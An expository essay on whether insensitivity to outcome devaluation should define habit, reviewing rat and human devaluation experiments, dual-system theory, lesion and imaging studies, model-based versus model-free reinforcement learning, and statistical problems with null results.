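# Should Outcome Insensitivity Define Habit?

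## How outcome insensitivity became the mark of habit

Psychologists who study learning usually call a behaviour a habit when a familiar situation triggers it regardless of its outcome. Someone who walks into a dark room may flick the light switch because they want to read. They may also flick it simply because the room is dark, and do so again the next evening even though the switch is broken. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, uses the light switch to illustrate that similar movements can have either origin, so an observer cannot tell which it was by watching the movement.

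Since about 1980, researchers have usually tested whether a behaviour is a habit by making its result less valuable. An animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food repellent, and the animal is then given the lever again. If it presses as much as before, the pressing shows outcome insensitivity, which means that a behaviour does not change when its result loses value or when it stops producing that result. Many researchers treat this insensitivity as what makes the pressing a habit, while others think it is a poor mark of habit.

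### Two theories of why the rat presses

Those experiments grew out of an older quarrel about instrumental learning, the kind of learning in which what an animal does determines whether it gets something good or avoids something bad. (In Pavlovian learning, by contrast, food follows a bell or a light whatever the animal does.)

According to the 1911 version of Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, a reward strengthens the connection between an animal's situation and the response it has just made. The animal acquires a stimulus-response (S-R) association, a learned link through which a cue activates a response without any representation of the result. Clark Hull put such links at the centre of his theory of behaviour in 1943. In a theory of this kind, reward matters only during learning. As Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, once the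 reward has strengthened the link, the animal keeps no information about the reward, so a later change in its value cannot directly affect the response.

Edward Tolman objected, from the 1930s on, that animals expect particular results and act on those expectations. In later terms, they learn a response-outcome (R-O) association, a link between a response and the result it produces. (Nelson and some others call this "action-outcome".) On Tolman's view, a rat is capable of goal-directed action, which is behaviour caused by a representation of the result it produces together with that result's present value. Both are needed. If a rat cannot consult the present value of the pellets, or does not know that pressing produces them, it will keep pressing even when it detests them.

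William James accepted both ideas. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021) quotes his remark that habitual "action goes on of itself" and notes that he also allowed goals to start a habit or correct it. Later generations took sides, and for decades they had no good way to settle the matter, since a hungry rat that presses a lever for pellets fits both theories equally well. The theories make different predictions only if the pellets lose their value after the rat has learned to press, and the rat has had no chance to find out what pressing now leads to.

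### Spoiling the food

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a result worthless or unpleasant after training, then tests whether the behaviour that used to earn it declines. One method with rats is to let the animal eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, repeating this until it refuses the food. A milder method is to let the animal eat its fill of the food before the test. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which each animal learns two actions for two foods, for example pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution, and then eats its fill of one of them.

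The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it delivers nothing. This is an extinction test, which withholds the food so that the rat cannot learn anything new about pressing during the test, except that the food has stopped coming, which it can learn whether or not it has gone off the food. If the lever did deliver the nauseating pellets, a rat with only an S-R association would press, get a pellet it detests and press less from then on, because the bad result punishes the response. A rat with an R-O association would press less too, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart. When the food is withheld, only a rat that combines its memory that pressing gives pellets with its later discovery that the pellets are vile has a reason to hold back from the start.

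Experimenters then often run the version with food, called the reacquisition test, to check the aversion. If the devalued rats press less than the controls, the aversion was real.

The first attempts to show that rats press less for a devalued outcome failed. Perez and Dickinson count three between 1974 and 1980. In the last of them, Adams (1980) gave rats one session in which every press earned a sugar pellet and four half-hour sessions on an interval schedule, in which a press earned a pellet only after an average of one minute had passed. Adams then used lithium chloride to give the rats an aversion to the pellets. In extinction, when presses earned nothing, these rats pressed as much as the controls did. They pressed less once presses earned pellets again, which showed that they had the aversion but had not acted on it in extinction. Without later evidence, this result could have been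 taken to support Thorndike and Hull, or to suggest that the procedure could not detect goal-directed control in any animal.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the positive result that made the negative one interpretable. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated strictly within a session. By Nelson's account, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and 50 more at an average of nine presses each, which is modest training. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group to the free food. All the rats had therefore been ill and had developed an aversion to a familiar food, but the groups differed in whether pressing had produced that food. The rats with an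 aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction, and reacquisition tests confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong.

A general loss of appetite or a distaste for the test box cannot easily explain this, and a pure S-R association cannot explain it at all. Four years later, Dickinson concluded that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological model" (quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*). In that model, knowledge of the goal controls the action.

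### What more practice did

Practice might explain why the rats in the 1980 study had not acted on what their food was worth, even though rats can do so. Both common sense and older learning theory hold that practice turns actions into habits. Adams (1982), which Nelson describes at length, tested this idea with overtraining, which is practice far beyond what an animal needs to learn a response. Rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one per press. Half of each group then acquired an aversion to the reward.

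After 100 rewards, the averse rats pressed significantly less in extinction than their controls, but after 500 the two groups pressed at comparable rates. When the rewards came back, averse rats pressed less than controls at both levels of training, so the overtrained rats had acquired the aversion too. Other laboratories have repeated the effect in rats several times, though *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to produce it in people.

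Because each press earned one reward, the overtrained rats had both pressed more and eaten more, and either could have made them insensitive to devaluation. Adams tried to separate the two. In one follow-up, rats pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Those that did this in two days still pressed less after devaluation, while those that spread the same work over ten days did not. In another, rats that earned 100 rewards, the second 50 at an average of ten presses each, pressed less after devaluation, and rats that went on to earn 500 did not. A further group pressed as much as the lightly trained rats but received as much food as the overtrained ones, most of it free, with the lever out of the box. Those rats did not press less after devaluation either. The loss of sensitivity therefore came at least partly from how much of the food the rats had received and not from how often they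 had pressed, which is a problem for the view that the experiment simply shows repetition making a habit.

The reward schedule mattered too. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared interval schedules with ratio schedules, on which each press has a fixed chance of producing a reward regardless of how much time has passed. Even when the chance of reward per press was matched, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The rats in the 1980 study had been trained mainly on an interval schedule.

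Dickinson's 1985 paper *Actions and Habits* explained these findings with the dual-system framework, the view that two separable systems control learned behaviour, one goal-directed (R-O) and one habitual (S-R). Roughly, Tolman was right about the rat early in training and Thorndike about the rat after long practice. Studies of brain lesions later supported this division. Dickinson proposed that R-O learning depends on the correlation the animal experiences between its rate of pressing and the rate of food. On a ratio schedule, pressing twice as fast brings twice the food, whereas on an interval schedule, pressing faster than a fairly slow pace brings almost no extra food. Perez and Dickinson add that a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it samples few different rates and so experiences little correlation.

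### Cutting the connection instead

Spoiling the food shows whether a behaviour depends on what its result is worth. A second procedure, contingency degradation, targets the animal's knowledge of what its behaviour does. It changes the arrangement so that the result no longer depends on the behaviour, for example by delivering it whether or not the behaviour occurs. Hammond (1980) gave rats a fixed chance of food for the first press in any second and varied the chance of food at the end of a second without a press. When the two chances were equal, the rats did not keep up their pressing.

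That result isn't decisive, because a rat with a lot of free food also spends more time eating, which interferes with pressing. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) controlled for this by making the free food either the same as the earned food or a different kind. Rats pressed less when it was the same, which is when pressing got them nothing they would not have had anyway.

In a harsher variant, Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) made pressing a lever delay a reward. They first trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then added a sugar solution, delivered at random about every 30 seconds, but a press on one of the levers postponed the next delivery. Both levers still yielded pellets. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut back on the one that delayed the sugar solution, while rats that had earned 360 on each continued to press both equally. Overtraining was again associated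 with insensitivity, this time to the effect of pressing.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, accordingly define an action as goal-directed when it is sensitive to changes in both the value of its result and the causal relation between the action and the result. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most of the research uses devaluation, a change in the result's value, as its main test.

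### An example with invented numbers

The figures below are made up, in lever presses per minute, for an experiment on the plan of Adams's 1982 study.

| Training | Test | Control group | Devalued group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (100 pellets) | Extinction, no food | 10 | 4 |
| Short (100 pellets) | Reacquisition, food returns | 14 | 2 |
| Long (500 pellets) | Extinction, no food | 16 | 15 |
| Long (500 pellets) | Reacquisition, food returns | 18 | 3 |

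After short training, the devalued rats press 6 times a minute less than controls, although nothing that happens at the lever gives them a new reason to press less. The standard reading attributes the gap to an R-O association combined with the lowered value of the pellets. After long training the gap is only 1, which in a real experiment would probably be indistinguishable from differences between individual rats, and the standard reading is that the pressing has become an S-R habit. The last row supports that reading. If the long-trained devalued rats had pressed 17 times a minute when the food returned, the most likely explanation would be that they had never come to dislike it, and their rate of 15 in extinction would not be evidence of habit.

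Real results are often less clear-cut. Suppose the long-trained devalued rats had pressed 10 times a minute and their controls 16. The difference of 6 is the same as for the short-trained rats, so by subtraction the two groups are equally sensitive. By proportion, the long-trained rats are less sensitive, because they pressed 37.5 per cent less than their controls, while the short-trained rats pressed 60 per cent less than theirs. The idea of outcome insensitivity does not specify which calculation an experimenter should use.

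Then there is the 4 in the first row. The short-trained rats press less for food they detest, but they do press. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, takes the same pattern from Dickinson's 1985 paper and makes a puzzle of it: if the pressing is habitual, why does devaluation affect it at all, and if it is goal-directed, why does any of it survive? His answer is that two processes drive the same pressing at once. Perez and Dickinson build this into their model, where the total strength of a response is

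*I* × *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the strength of the goal-directed system, *h* is the strength of the habit system, and *I* is 1 while the animal values the outcome and 0 after complete devaluation. Complete devaluation therefore removes the contribution of *g* and leaves *h*. Applied roughly to the table, this gives *g* = 6 and *h* = 4 after short training, and *g* = 1 and *h* = 15 after long training. These values are rough because the model uses an S-shaped function to turn the total into a probability of responding, so presses per minute would not divide so neatly. Both systems contribute to the short-trained rats' responding, so an experimenter who reports that these rats "are goal-directed" leaves out the habit system's contribution.

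### What the word "habit" names

On Butterfill's usage, only the processes that trigger and guide an action can be habitual, not the action itself. Most people use the word less strictly, and "habit" can name three different things. It can name an observable behaviour, such as lever pressing, or the association in memory behind that behaviour, which persists even while the rat is asleep. It can also name the process in which the sight of the lever activates the association and produces a press. Wood et al. mostly mean the association. They hold that people can override the response it brings to mind, in which case a habit exists in memory but there is no habitual behaviour to observe. Outcome insensitivity is a property of behaviour, so any claim about an association or a process that rests on it is an inference.

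How risky the inference is depends on whether insensitivity is used as a defining criterion, which specifies what makes something a habit, or as a diagnostic criterion, which is only evidence that something is a habit. Litmus paper, for example, is diagnostic. It turns red in acid, and the colour is good evidence of an acid, but turning litmus red is not what makes something an acid. If the paper gives a wrong result, chemists conclude that the paper is faulty.

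The dual-system framework defines habit by the S-R association, and the devaluation test appears to be only a diagnostic for it. The literature has not kept to this distinction. Perez and Dickinson call insensitivity to outcome value and to the causal relation "the cardinal feature of habitual behavior". Balleine and Dezfouli find numerous papers that define a habit as an action with that insensitivity, and they complain that the field lacks a positive definition. The choice matters in practice when, for example, a rat keeps pressing for spoiled food because it is confused about which food the lever gave. This rat has a habit by stipulation if insensitivity defines habit, but it is a false positive if insensitivity is only diagnostic. In the second case, it makes sense to ask how common such false positives are and how to screen them out.

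Outcome insensitivity may define habit, or it may be only one sign of habit, which would then need a different definition. There are three rival definitions. Wood et al. define a habit as an association between a recurring cue and a response, built up by repeating a rewarded response in a stable setting. The cue then brings the response directly to mind, whatever the person's present goals. According to Watson and colleagues, health psychologists define habit by automaticity, a group of features that need not occur together, such as being fast, effortless, unintended, unconscious or hard to stop. Balleine and Dezfouli define habit by the action chunk, a series of actions that an animal selects and carries out as one unit, without evaluating the steps inside it.

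## The case for keeping outcome insensitivity

Defenders of outcome insensitivity begin with goal-directed action and define habit by contrast with it. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions for explaining an animal's behaviour by what it believes and wants. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, lists them as the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An animal meets the first by showing that it knows how its behaviour is related to the result, and the second by showing that it wants the result. In the lever experiments, researchers test for the belief with contingency degradation and for the desire with outcome devaluation.

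The argument then takes four steps:

1. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on a belief that it produces a certain result and on a desire for that result.
2. A habit is a learned behaviour that lacks this dependence.
3. Devaluation removes the desire and leaves alone whatever else drives the behaviour.
4. So devaluation does not change a habit.

Step 3 can fail, and Heyes and Dickinson give an example in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). An experimenter makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to alter their desire for sugar solution, and sees no change in the behaviour that gets them the solution. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that the shift from hunger to thirst changes what rats do, provided that they have already consumed the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience have not learned what the solution is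 worth when they are thirsty. Making them thirsty therefore does not change their desire for it, and the experimenter cannot conclude that the behaviour is independent of desire.

The four steps also support an inference only from habit to insensitivity. To conclude that a rat that keeps pressing does so out of habit, an experimenter must assume that any learned behaviour that is not goal-directed is habitual, and must trust a null result.

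Heyes and Dickinson defend their conditions on practical grounds more than logical ones. People readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even a sunflower's turning towards the light, and they can adjust such an explanation to fit almost any observation. Researchers therefore need to settle what would count against it. In one of their cases, a pigeon pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The arrangement was then changed so that each peck cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and gradually stopped. Once it had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials.

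Their critics, Allen and Bekoff, had suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food gets it food, because food sometimes arrives. The cycles count against this. Food that came when the pigeon had held back restarted the pecking, though it should have taught a rational bird to keep holding back.

The pigeon is also a counterexample to step 2 as it stands. Its pecking is learned and does not depend on a belief that pecking works, but the dual-system framework classes it as Pavlovian rather than habitual, because it was produced by pairing the signal with food. Defenders therefore have to restrict step 2 to instrumental behaviour.

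### What the test offers that its rivals lack

Health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and researchers who study skill often measure how fast people perform it. Automaticity and speed are both matters of degree, and Watson and colleagues object that many such approaches give no clear threshold at which a goal-directed action becomes a habit. They argue that the dual-system framework does give one, because a behaviour either depends on the value of its result or does not.

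In practice the threshold is less clear. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment with food rewards in which about a third of the participants responded more for the food they still valued, while the rest responded about equally for both foods. The average difference across the whole group was statistically significant, so the usual analysis would have classed the group as goal-directed even though most of its members were not. Watson and colleagues think that observable behaviour lies on a continuum, because the habitual and goal-directed systems compete and cooperate. They also mention a way to keep the sharp line, which is that each response might be either habitual or goal-directed, with an animal switching so rapidly between the two that its total over many minutes falls somewhere in between. If so, the threshold applies to the process behind each response, and a total count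 of lever presses can't show it clearly.

A second attraction is that the test works across species. Rats can't answer a questionnaire about automaticity, but an experimenter can make an outcome less valuable to a rat or a person and count responses. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue for such shared animal and human models, and hold that associative theories can capture the ordinary idea that people act on beliefs and desires. The animal and human tests are less closely matched than they first appear, because a rat learns through nausea that its pellets are bad, whereas a human participant may only hear from the experimenter that one kind of token no longer counts, and then has to remember and apply that instruction.

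The best reason to keep the test is probably that it separates habit from skill. A good tennis player returns a serve too fast for deliberation, but lets the ball go by if the umpire has already called a fault. A criterion based on speed would classify that return as a habit, while the devaluation test classifies it as goal-directed, which seems right. The test can also distinguish two performances of the same movement. In a 2013 experiment by Gremel and Costa, which Watson and colleagues describe, mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. Their pressing was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in the other.

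The test also distinguishes habit from frequency. Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a two-stage training method shifted mice from goal-directed to habitual control. After the shift, some mice kept responding at the same rate and others responded less. A researcher who measured habit by how often an animal responds would have missed the shift in the mice that responded less.

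### Lesions that turn one kind of pressing into the other

A clear and convenient test can still group together behaviours that have nothing else in common. Defenders answer this worry with evidence from the brain, much of it from the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. In rats, the relevant parts are the dorsolateral striatum, towards the outside, and the dorsomedial striatum, towards the middle.

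In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) compared rats with dorsolateral damage to rats given a sham operation, which leaves the region intact. All of them learned to press a lever for sugar on interval schedules, which tend to make pressing insensitive. Some rats then received lithium chloride, which gave them an aversion to the sugar, while controls received harmless saline. The aversion reduced sugar consumption by a similar amount in rats with and without the damage, so the lesion had not altered the aversion itself. In the extinction test, the sham-operated rats kept pressing despite their aversion, while the rats with dorsolateral damage reduced their pressing. A second experiment added a group with dorsomedial damage, and again only the dorsolateral group pressed significantly less after devaluation.

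Damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats more responsive to the value of their food. A general impairment cannot explain this result, because brain damage usually makes an animal worse at a task. Yin and colleagues conclude that the dorsolateral striatum is necessary for habit formation and that control reverts to the goal-directed system without it.

Dorsomedial damage has the opposite effect. Yin and others reported in 2005 that rats without a working dorsomedial striatum became insensitive to devaluation and contingency degradation, under conditions in which intact rats respond to both. The two sets of results form a double dissociation, because loss of one region removes insensitivity and loss of the other removes sensitivity. If insensitive rats were merely less attentive or less able, one kind of damage might make rats insensitive, but it would be odd for damage to a neighboring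 region to make them sensitive.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a similar division. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats*, compared limited with extended training. Normal rats were sensitive to the reward's value after limited training but not after extended training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic region were insensitive after either amount. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, summarise the lesion work as linking the prelimbic region to goal-directed action and the neighbouring infralimbic region to habit.

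Because lesions are permanent, they leave open whether the damaged rats never formed a habit or formed one but could not express it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) offers evidence on this question from overtrained mice, which kept pressing a lever both when its outcome lost value and when pressing cancelled the outcome. When the experimenters chemically inhibited the dorsolateral striatum in such mice, their sensitivity to both changes returned. The mice must have kept some knowledge of what pressing produced, even while their behaviour showed no sign of it.

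In all these experiments the researchers measured habit by insensitivity, mostly to devaluation, so the findings presuppose the criterion. A critic who defines habit by automaticity could accept all of them and still say that nobody had measured habit. But the findings do lend the criterion some support. If the continued pressing of overtrained rats reflected a mix of confusion, boredom and noisy data, we would have little reason to expect it to disappear when one small brain region stops working.

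The lesion findings suggest that the devaluation test draws a useful distinction, but this is compatible with insensitivity being only diagnostic of habit. A researcher could use the same evidence to define a habit as whatever the dorsolateral system produces, with devaluation as the ordinary way of detecting it. The two positions disagree about a response that depends on the dorsolateral striatum but drops when its outcome loses value. A defender of the outcome-insensitivity definition has to deny that this response is a habit, while someone who treats the test as diagnostic can say that the test missed a habit.

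### Putamen activity and the full piggy bank

The human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum is the posterior putamen. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) scanned 199 people, including 55 psychiatric patients, while they learned to swipe left or right for gold and silver coins. Training took 12 to 20 minutes, split into 20 blocks. The experimenters then devalued one kind of coin by telling participants that its piggy bank was full. In a final test, participants swiped freely for 90 seconds without seeing any coins.

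The measure of habit was the share of swipes towards the coin that still counted. A share of 1 means the participant swiped only for that coin, and 0.5 means no preference. Scores clustered near those two values, and a statistical model fitted to 108 of the healthy participants gave a boundary of 0.648. By that cut-off, 104 of the 199 participants were goal-directed and 95 were habitual.

Johri and colleagues then tried to predict each person's group from brain activity during training, before either coin had lost its value. Among the 108, a pattern in the left posterior putamen classified people correctly about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about half by guessing. They applied the same pattern unchanged to new people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.67 in 36 healthy participants and 0.74 in the patients. They found nothing reliable in the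 anterior caudate or two prefrontal areas. They note that these results don't show that the putamen is a cause of the difference.

This study relies more heavily on the criterion than the lesion work does, because the devaluation score supplied the labels that the brain data were used to predict. There is some reason to doubt those labels. The coins came on a ratio schedule, which left behaviour sensitive to devaluation in the 1983 rat experiments, and Watson and colleagues report that animals trained on two responses for two outcomes do not form habits. The animal work suggests that less than 20 minutes of such training would produce hardly any habits, but Johri and colleagues classed nearly half their sample as habitual.

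Forgetting may account for part of this. Among the 108, people who could later say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to count as goal-directed, while knowing which swipe went with which cue did not predict habit. Someone who has forgotten which swipe wins gold will score about 0.5 without having any habit. The experimenters excluded people who failed to pick the valuable coins from a display, but this tested only whether participants knew which coin was worthless. However, knowledge that people can report may be a poor guide to an S-R association, as Johri and colleagues say, and the prediction held, at 0.63, after they statistically removed task-related, psychological and demographic differences. The putamen result is still weaker support for the criterion than its sample size suggests.

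### Mice that switched from one trial to the next

Devaluation tests usually measure behavior once early in training and once late, and researchers have tended to assume that it changes gradually in between. *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2025) outlines an experiment at Johns Hopkins University that followed the change trial by trial. *Nature Communications* published the full study in March 2026. The mice always had water in their home cages, but it was acidic and they did not much like it. In the task, they could earn plain water by responding to one sound and not to another.

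The mice were not very thirsty, so they alternated between responding to the rewarded sound and ignoring it, although they had learned to tell the sounds apart as quickly as thirsty mice did. The researchers interpreted these fluctuations as goal-directed behaviour, with the mice responding when they wanted plain water. After thousands of trials the fluctuations stopped abruptly, and each mouse then responded to the rewarded sound every time. Johns Hopkins University's *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows* reports that some mice later returned to goal-directed behaviour.

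The team therefore identified habit first by the end of the fluctuations, and used devaluation as a check. After the switch, behaviour was insensitive to devaluation, movements had become automatic, and the pupils reacted more strongly. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum on both sides of the brain prevented the switch. In recordings, dorsolateral activity related to the outcome fell sharply on the trial of the switch, and dorsomedial activity fell a few trials later, while the response to the sound remained.

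This is better evidence for the defenders than the putamen study, because a separate sign showed when the behavior changed and the devaluation test then gave a matching result. The sudden switch also fits the idea that the sharp threshold corresponds to something real in the animal. However, the first sign is not wholly independent of the devaluation test, because a mouse that responds whether or not it wants the water is already showing a kind of insensitivity to the water's value. The movements also became automatic, so someone who defines habit by automaticity could cite the same mice as evidence.

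### Computed values and cached values

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a reason why a brain would contain a system that ignores what food is worth. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* draws on reinforcement learning, the theory of how an animal or a machine can learn from reward which actions to take. It matches the two systems to two ways of working out how good an action is.

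A model-based system predicts what the action will lead to and evaluates that result. In notation adapted from Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, the value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [ *R*(*s′*) + *γ* *V*(*s′*) ]

The sum covers every situation *s′* that might come next. *T* is the probability of reaching *s′*, *R* is the reward there, and *V* is the value of what can follow *s′*. The discount factor *γ*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. *T* corresponds to the belief in Heyes and Dickinson's account, and *R* to the desire.

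A model-free system keeps a cached value instead, which is a stored estimate of how good an action has been, without a record of which result made it good. After each action it computes a prediction error *δ*, the gap between what the action brought and what the stored value predicted, and moves the stored value part of the way:

*δ* = *R*(*s′*) + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η* × *δ*

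Here max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the stored value of the best action available in the next situation, and *η* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The animal updates an action's stored value only when it performs that action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar solution. Each action produces food half the time. A pellet is worth 10 to the rat and the sugar solution 8, and each trial ends with the food, so the terms with *γ* are zero. The model-based value is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for pressing and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for pulling. After long training, the cached values will have settled close to the same figures, so both systems favour the lever.

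Now the rat eats some pellets away from the lever and falls ill, which lowers the worth of a pellet from 10 to −2. The next time the rat computes the model-based value of pressing, it is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so a rat using this value turns to the chain. The cached value is still 5, because the rat has not pressed since its illness and so has had no prediction error to change it. The last two rows of the table show the first two presses once the lever is working again, if each brings a pellet and *η* = 0.1.

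| Moment | Model-based: press | Model-based: pull | Cached: press | Cached: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| After the illness, before any press | −1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| After one press and a bad pellet | −1 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| After a second press and a bad pellet | −1 | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |

On the first press, *δ* is −2 − 5 = −7, and adding a tenth of that lowers the cached value from 5 to 4.3. On the second press, *δ* is −2 − 4.3 = −6.3, which lowers the cached value to 3.67, and the chain looks better for the first time.

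In an extinction test, the first press produces no pellet, so *δ* is 0 − 5 = −5 and the cached value drops to 4.5. It drops by the same amount in a control rat that still likes pellets, because how much a rat values pellets doesn't affect the calculation when none arrives. Both rats slow down at the same pace, the pattern experimenters call habitual.

The *γ* term matters when there are steps between an action and its outcome. Suppose a press drops a pellet into a tray, and the rat must then go to the tray to eat it. Illness from eating at the tray can lower the cached value of eating there, but the value of pressing stays the same until the rat presses again and updates it using the lowered value of the next step.

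Daw and colleagues also tried to explain the effect of practice. A model-based system makes good use of limited experience but needs a lot of computation, while a cached value takes little computation to look up but many trials to become accurate. They suggest that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain at the time. This favours the model-based system early on, but after long training the cached values can be reliable enough to take over.

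The account gives defenders a reason they previously lacked for why insensitivity should follow from the way a behaviour is produced. But it fits their theory imperfectly, because an S-R association involves no evaluation, whereas a model-free system compares stored values and picks the highest. Watson and colleagues report a similar objection from Miller and others, who consider both systems largely goal-directed and attribute habit to repetition alone. Watson and colleagues add that many researchers use the computational model to estimate how much weight each person gives to the two systems, and a continuous weight has no obvious point at which habit begins.

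Cached values also affect the two halves of outcome insensitivity differently. A model-free rat does not respond to a change in the value of its food until it has pressed again, but if pressing stops producing food, each unrewarded press lowers the stored value and the rat gradually stops pressing. To count this behaviour as habitual, a defender has to define insensitivity as no change before the animal has had new experience of the action.

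## Does insensitivity show that a behaviour is a habit?

The argument for the criterion is that habits are insensitive to the outcome's value, but experimenters have to work backwards and infer a habit from unchanged pressing. That inference can be wrong for several reasons. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real change. The rat may have been confused. The experimenter may have spoiled something the rat was not working for, or may have tried to spoil the right outcome and failed.

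### A verdict based on finding no difference

Experimenters test whether devalued animals differ significantly from controls. By convention, a difference is significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty when devaluation has no effect. If the difference is significant, they call the behaviour goal-directed, and if it isn't, they usually call it a habit. But an experiment can miss a real difference. The probability that it will detect one of a given size is its power, which depends heavily on the number of animals.

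Suppose, using invented numbers, that devaluation cuts pressing by 4 presses a minute and that the standard deviation within each group is 5. An experiment with 8 rats per group would find a significant difference only about 32 per cent of the time. The other two thirds of experiments would report a habit in rats that were taking account of their food's value. Raising the power to 80 per cent would take about 26 rats per group. Watson and colleagues note that animal studies often have too little power. A small, noisy experiment usually makes it harder for researchers to get the result they hope for, but it makes researchers who hope to find a habit more likely to report one.

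The length of the test also matters. The gap between the groups is often widest early in extinction and narrows as both stop pressing, so an experimenter who averages over a long session is more likely to find no difference. Watson and colleagues warn that researchers can unintentionally bias their findings this way. Analysing only the early minutes can also mislead, since Dezfouli and others found in 2014 that goal-directed responding can return later in the test. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the time window before they see the data and publishing response curves for the whole session, but they do not always do so.

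Equivalence tests would also help. The experimenter first decides how small a difference must be to count as negligible, say 3 presses a minute in either direction, and then calls the groups equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. In the earlier invented example, the long-trained devalued rats pressed 1 time a minute less than their controls. With 8 rats per group and a standard deviation of 5, the 90 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, would run from −3.4 to 5.4, so the data would fit both no effect and a substantial one. With 40 rats per group, the interval would run from −0.9 to 2.9, which is within the 3-press limit, and the experimenter could call the groups equivalent.

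A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data if devaluation has no effect by their probability if it has an effect of some plausible size. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect, while a factor near 1 means the experiment was uninformative. An ordinary significance test can give a non-significant result in either case.

### Confused, exploring or badly taught

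Good statistics can establish that devaluation made no difference to an animal's behaviour, but the reason may not be habit. Watson and colleagues note that the animal may not have learned what its responses produce, or it may be confused, apathetic or exploring. An animal that notices the lever no longer delivers food has a reason to try everything in the box again, including the response that used to produce the food it now dislikes.

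These explanations are easier to rule out when there is little to learn. A rat with one lever and one food can hardly mix up its outcomes, but a person with two keys and two rewards can. Experimenters therefore often test people on which response earned which reward, and exclude those who fail.

Another solution is to use a task in which habit predicts a difference between conditions. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* describes one in which some outcomes lost their value, some gained value and others did not change. Participants responded more for outcomes that had become worthless than for outcomes that had always been worthless. They also responded more for outcomes that were still valuable than for outcomes that had just become valuable. In both comparisons, they favoured the response they had practised, although they knew very well which outcome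 each cue and response led to. General confusion would not explain errors in that direction.

Practice should reduce confusion and strengthen habit, so its effect can also help tell the two apart. The rats in Adams's 1982 study became less sensitive to devaluation with more training, so confusion is a poor explanation of their lever pressing.

### Spoiling the wrong thing

Behaviour that persists after an outcome loses its value is not necessarily a habit, because a different outcome may control it. For example, someone who keeps going to a weekly meeting after the biscuits have gone stale may be going for the company. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Kicking the habit*, therefore set two conditions for a valid test. It must be sensitive enough to detect goal-directed control, and it must target the outcome that might control the behaviour. They call the second condition the information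 criterion.

The "fabulous fruit game" is one of the most widely used tasks in research on human habits. A picture of a fruit appears, and the player presses a left or right key. The correct key produces a picture of another fruit, along with points. On some items, called "incongruent", the fruit that is the cue for one key is also the result of pressing the other. A player who remembers only that pears go with the left key will therefore be right about pears as a cue and wrong about them as a result, or the reverse. The game's designers reasoned that people cope with such items by linking the cue directly to the key and ignoring the result. After training, the experimenters declare some of the fruits worthless. If a player's key presses do not adjust, researchers usually conclude that the presses are habitual.

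De Houwer and colleagues suspected that players cared about the points, not the fruit. In three experiments modelled on the originals, they told players that responses that had earned points no longer would, and that the alternative responses now would. Players switched their responses, even on the incongruent items. They evidently knew about the points, which could have been controlling their behaviour throughout and which the original test had left unchanged.

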